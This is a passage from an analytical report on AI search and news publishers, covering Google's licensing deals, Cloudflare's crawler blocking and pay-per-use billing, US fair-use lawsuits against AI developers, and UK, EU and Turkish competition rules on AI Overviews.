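| 7% (the 2025 survey) | 50 million | $1.0 million |
| 10% (the earlier estimate for Overviews alone) | 72 million | $1.4 million |
| 40% (Chartbeat's annual decline by September 2026) | 288 million | $5.8 million |

On these assumptions, Google's fee is about four times the advertising income the site lost to Overviews, and roughly equal to its loss from all causes. If advertising earned $31 per thousand page views, the loss in the last row would rise to $8.9 million and exceed the fee.

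The comparison makes the deal look better by leaving out subscriptions that the missing visitors might have bought. The payment may also replace money the publisher was already getting from Showcase, which most major British publishers joined and which paid the national ones at least £1 million a year. Google says it still renews Showcase agreements, but Ponsford reports that it is offering the new deals to its Showcase partners in Britain.

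A larger site could lose much more than $6 million. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026. At $20 per thousand, those visits would have been worth $16 million, about as much as OpenAI reportedly pays the company in a year. Publishers with such a license can therefore use one AI company's payments to make up for visits that another has stopped sending.

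### Whether one deal leads to another

If rivalry between AI companies has created a market for news, some of them should have signed deals because a competitor had. The order of events is consistent with this. Google announced its first AI deals in December 2025, after OpenAI and Microsoft had made theirs (Ponsford, 2025, *Google announces AI deals with publishers*). But no AI company is known to have cited a rival's contract as its reason, and Google's deals have another plausible explanation.

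The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content on 9 December 2025, the same week that Google announced the deals. Such deals take longer than a week to negotiate, but publishers had been complaining to regulators for months. Jason Kint, the head of Digital Content Next, thinks Google is repeating what it did with Showcase, which he sees as a response to threats by Australia and the European Union to make it pay for news. Ponsford notes that Showcase payments were most generous in Australia, where legislators pressed Google hardest. That supports Kint's view that Google pays to keep regulators away as much as to keep up with OpenAI.

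There is better evidence that publishers sign because other publishers have. An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that if a publisher opts out while a competitor has a deal, the competitor gets both the cash and what little traffic there is. "There is no upside to saying no," said the adviser, who called this a prisoner's dilemma.

If one publisher withdraws from Google's AI Overviews, Google can still write answers from other newspapers' reports, so the publisher does not recover most of its lost visits. For a single publisher, the practical choice is between $6 million and almost nothing. If most publishers withdrew together, the answers would get worse and Google would have more reason to raise its offer. Competition between publishers therefore weakens their position in these negotiations, even though competition between AI companies should strengthen it.

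Some publishers are trying to negotiate together. A British coalition called SPUR is working on a common framework for dealing with AI companies. Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's relations with publishers for 13 years, thinks publishers should also block crawlers together and sell access through a shared service. But a joint refusal to sell could break competition law, as could a joint slowdown by AI developers.

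Google's contracts reportedly run for two years and include promises not to sue. One person with close knowledge of Google described the deals to Ponsford as "renting peace" and said they will go away. The adviser expects the payments to stop if Google wins the consumer AI market. If they are right, publishers benefit if the AI race stays close, even though the race encouraged Google to start answering their readers' questions.

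### Blocking crawlers and charging them

AI companies can ignore a robots.txt file, but Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for more than 20 percent of websites, can block a crawler before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it also began letting some publishers charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if its operator agrees to pay.

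A year later, Cloudflare said that paying for each crawl was not enough. It had found that more than half of the traffic from legitimate crawlers went to refetching unchanged pages, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare proposed that AI companies instead pay publishers when their work appears in an answer.

Payment by crawl and payment by use can earn a publisher very different amounts. If crawlers fetch an article ten times at one cent each, the publisher earns 10 cents no matter how many answers the article contributes to. At a dollar per thousand answers, the publisher would earn $50 if the article contributed to 50,000 answers and nothing if it contributed to none. Payment by use rewards articles on subjects people ask about, while payment by crawl covers some of the cost of serving pages that never appear in an answer.

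Cloudflare announced the change with two small partners. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. Neither disclosed a price. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a trial, opened at the end of September, in which AI companies report each use of a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and passes the money to the publisher. Southern's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) describes a separate service, in closed testing, that charges AI agents for each request.

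This arrangement relies on buyers to report honestly what they used. Counting citations would reward some of the wrong publishers, because an AI system can use an article without citing it or cite a page that does not support its answer. A company also pays only if it joins. In November, Cloudflare's chief executive said OpenAI was paying for hints about when pages change (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). These hints help OpenAI avoid unnecessary crawling, which is a different service from supplying the articles.

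Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, reports that Cloudflare would also block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements from 15 September. PPC Land adds that the default applies to new customers' websites and covers agents that browse on a user's behalf. Search crawlers are still allowed, including those that fetch pages for live AI answers. The default therefore makes it harder to train on a publisher's articles but does little to stop AI products from summarising them.

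Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, found that after large publishers blocked the crawlers, their total traffic fell 23 percent and their visits from real people fell 14 percent, relative to publishers that did not block them. The 23 percent figure includes visits by bots, which blocking is meant to reduce.

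The 14 percent figure is surprisingly high, because chatbots supply less than 1 percent of publishers' referrals. Lost links from chatbots can't explain it unless people who see a newspaper's name in an AI answer often visit the site later by another route. Publishers also chose whether to block, and those that did may have been losing readers for other reasons. The study is reason to doubt that blocking is harmless, but it doesn't establish how many readers publishers lose by doing it. It also provides little evidence about the effect of leaving AI Overviews, which publishers could not do by blocking an AI crawler.

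### What American courts have decided about copying

If courts ruled that AI companies may train on articles without permission, publishers would lose one of the main things they have to sell, though they could still charge for access to new reporting. In the United States, courts usually have to decide whether the copying was fair use. They consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was taken and the effect on the original's market.

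The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations have brought related claims. Together they say the companies copied 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In September 2026, Microsoft asked the court to rule that training on books and news articles is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers opposed the request in October, arguing that such a ruling would let technology companies freely copy whole articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The judge had not ruled by early November.

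The US government sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The distinction matters to news publishers because an answer made from a current article competes with that article more directly than a model trained on older articles does.

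The publishers want damages for each article. The legal minimum is normally $750 per work, which would come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. But the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so the number of awards could be far smaller.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, to settle claims over pirated copies. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June that training Claude on books was fair use, as was scanning print copies that Anthropic had bought. He did not extend that ruling to the library Anthropic had built from millions of pirated copies. The settlement avoided a trial and sets no precedent for news publishers' lawsuits.

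Alsup's ruling also contains some evidence of haste. He quoted Amodei on the "legal/practice/business slog" that Anthropic avoided by not buying the books at first. The quote shows that Anthropic wanted to save time and trouble, but not that it feared a particular rival. The settlement equaled about a week of revenue at the run rate Anthropic had reached by November 2026. It was a much heavier burden when Anthropic signed it, because the company was smaller then, but copying the books before paying for them has not so far stopped Anthropic from overtaking its largest competitor.

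Courts have sometimes treated harm to the market as decisive in fair use cases. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation had printed extracts from former President Ford's memoirs before they were published, and Time then cancelled a $12,500 payment for the right to print an extract. The Supreme Court called the effect on the market the most important element of fair use and ruled against The Nation. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas gave that factor the most weight when he ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed the ruling.

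Judges disagree about which kinds of harm count against fair use. In a case against Meta in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that AI could hurt authors by flooding the market with competing books, and that such harm would often defeat a claim of fair use. Meta won because the authors had presented almost no evidence of this harm. Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Several of the briefs OpenAI has quoted also argue against it. News publishers may have better evidence than the authors did, since the experiment by Agarwal and Sen shows that Google's AI summaries divert readers, though it did not measure the effect of ChatGPT's answers.

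Judges also disagree about whether the loss of a license fee is itself a harm. Bibas counted damage to a potential market for AI training data as a harm. Alsup and Chhabria did not, and Chhabria thought the argument was circular, because a publisher is owed a fee only if it already has the right to demand one. If other judges follow Bibas, every license that one AI company buys will help publishers show that another company has damaged a real market. Competition between AI companies for licenses would then help publishers in court as well as in negotiations.

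Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it, so a summary can take a publisher's readers without infringing copyright. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google under antitrust law in September 2025. It argues that Google coerced publishers into supplying content for its AI answers while cutting the traffic they depend on. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to PPC Land. The earlier ruling against Google's search monopoly may help Penske, but it did not cover Google's treatment of publishers, so Penske still has to prove that this treatment was illegal.

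### Britain's rules for Google

Regulators can give publishers a way to refuse without waiting for the courts. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first to do so. It can impose special rules on companies with entrenched power in a digital market, and it placed Google's search business in that category in October 2025. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, sets out what Google must do:

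- Let publishers withhold content gathered for search from the training and grounding of Google's AI, both inside search and in products such as the Gemini app.
- Explain how it uses their content and give them detailed figures on how people engage with it in AI answers.
- Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them.
- Refrain from penalising publishers that use the controls, for example by ranking them lower.

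Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The rules cover AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom and run until October 2030 unless the CMA changes them.

Tobitt's *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Google manager called letting publishers leave AI Overviews without affecting search a "huge engineering project". Google began testing a switch with some British website owners on the day of the CMA's decision. InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) explains that the switch removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Google Discover. The site then gets no visits from those features, but Google says the site's ordinary ranking will not suffer. The speed of the change suggests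 that engineering was not the only obstacle.

MediaCat's *Study* reports that many British publishers have since blocked Google's AI features from using their content. But they can only opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode together. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says the regulator considered separate controls but thought they might become too complicated. Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media Group, told Digiday he fears Google could one day add all of Discover, which many publishers could not afford to lose, to the same control.

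The rules don't require Google to remove articles its models have already been trained on, and Google may still use openly available datasets that contain withheld articles. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the Movement for an Open Web, objected that the rules provide no way to earn money and don't make clear how the CMA would enforce them.

Payment is the largest omission from the first measures on Google search by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would watch the effects of these measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. DMG Media, the Daily Mail's owner, and the consumer group Which? asked it to move faster. In June the CMA said it would start work on fair terms earlier if needed, but it still expects publishers to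 have a stronger bargaining position once they can refuse the use of their content.

Google's own deals could undermine that expectation. By late June, Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its paid AI program if they left AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). The rules forbid penalties for opting out, and one of their stated purposes is to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to take part in its AI features. But they do not mention paid deals. Google could reasonably argue that it need not pay for content a publisher has withheld. However, if the program's payments replace Showcase money that a publisher already relied on, losing them would feel much like a penalty.

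Google objected that the CMA's rules could restrict it more than its close AI rivals. The CMA replied that it was addressing Google's power in search, and it expects the controls to make access to publishers' content more equal. Since few publishers can realistically block Google's search crawler, a rule that applies only to Google may reduce an advantage it has over its rivals.

### The European Commission and Turkey

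The European Commission is investigating whether Google broke competition rules by using publishers' content for AI without appropriate payment or a workable way to refuse, according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge*. The investigation has not yet required Google to do anything. Google plans to offer its new opt-out from AI search worldwide, and the Commission has asked publishers whether they would use it. Their replies, due by 28 August 2026, could determine the outcome of the case, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If publishers say they would lose too much by opting out, the opt-out will look like a weak remedy.

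French publishers have complained to both national and EU regulators. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a press association had asked the national competition authority to order payment for AI Overviews. In October, five publisher groups complained to the European Commission about the features, which Google had launched in France on 22 July. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures. Any fine could reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue, but the money would not go to publishers.

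Turkey's competition authority has gone further on payment. In an interim order adopted on 8 October and announced on 2 November, it told Google not to discriminate between news publishers and to offer them terms that reflect the economic value of their content. Publishers must also be able to refuse AI use of that content without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. But Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement gives no deadline or technical method. It also doesn't explain how to value an article, so publishers and Google still have to agree on a price.

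The Turkish authority is also investigating whether AI Overviews and AI Mode shut out competing chatbots. If Google can use articles for free because publishers need its search engine, while OpenAI has to pay for them, Google has an advantage that does not come from better AI. Making Google pay would then help its rivals as well as publishers.
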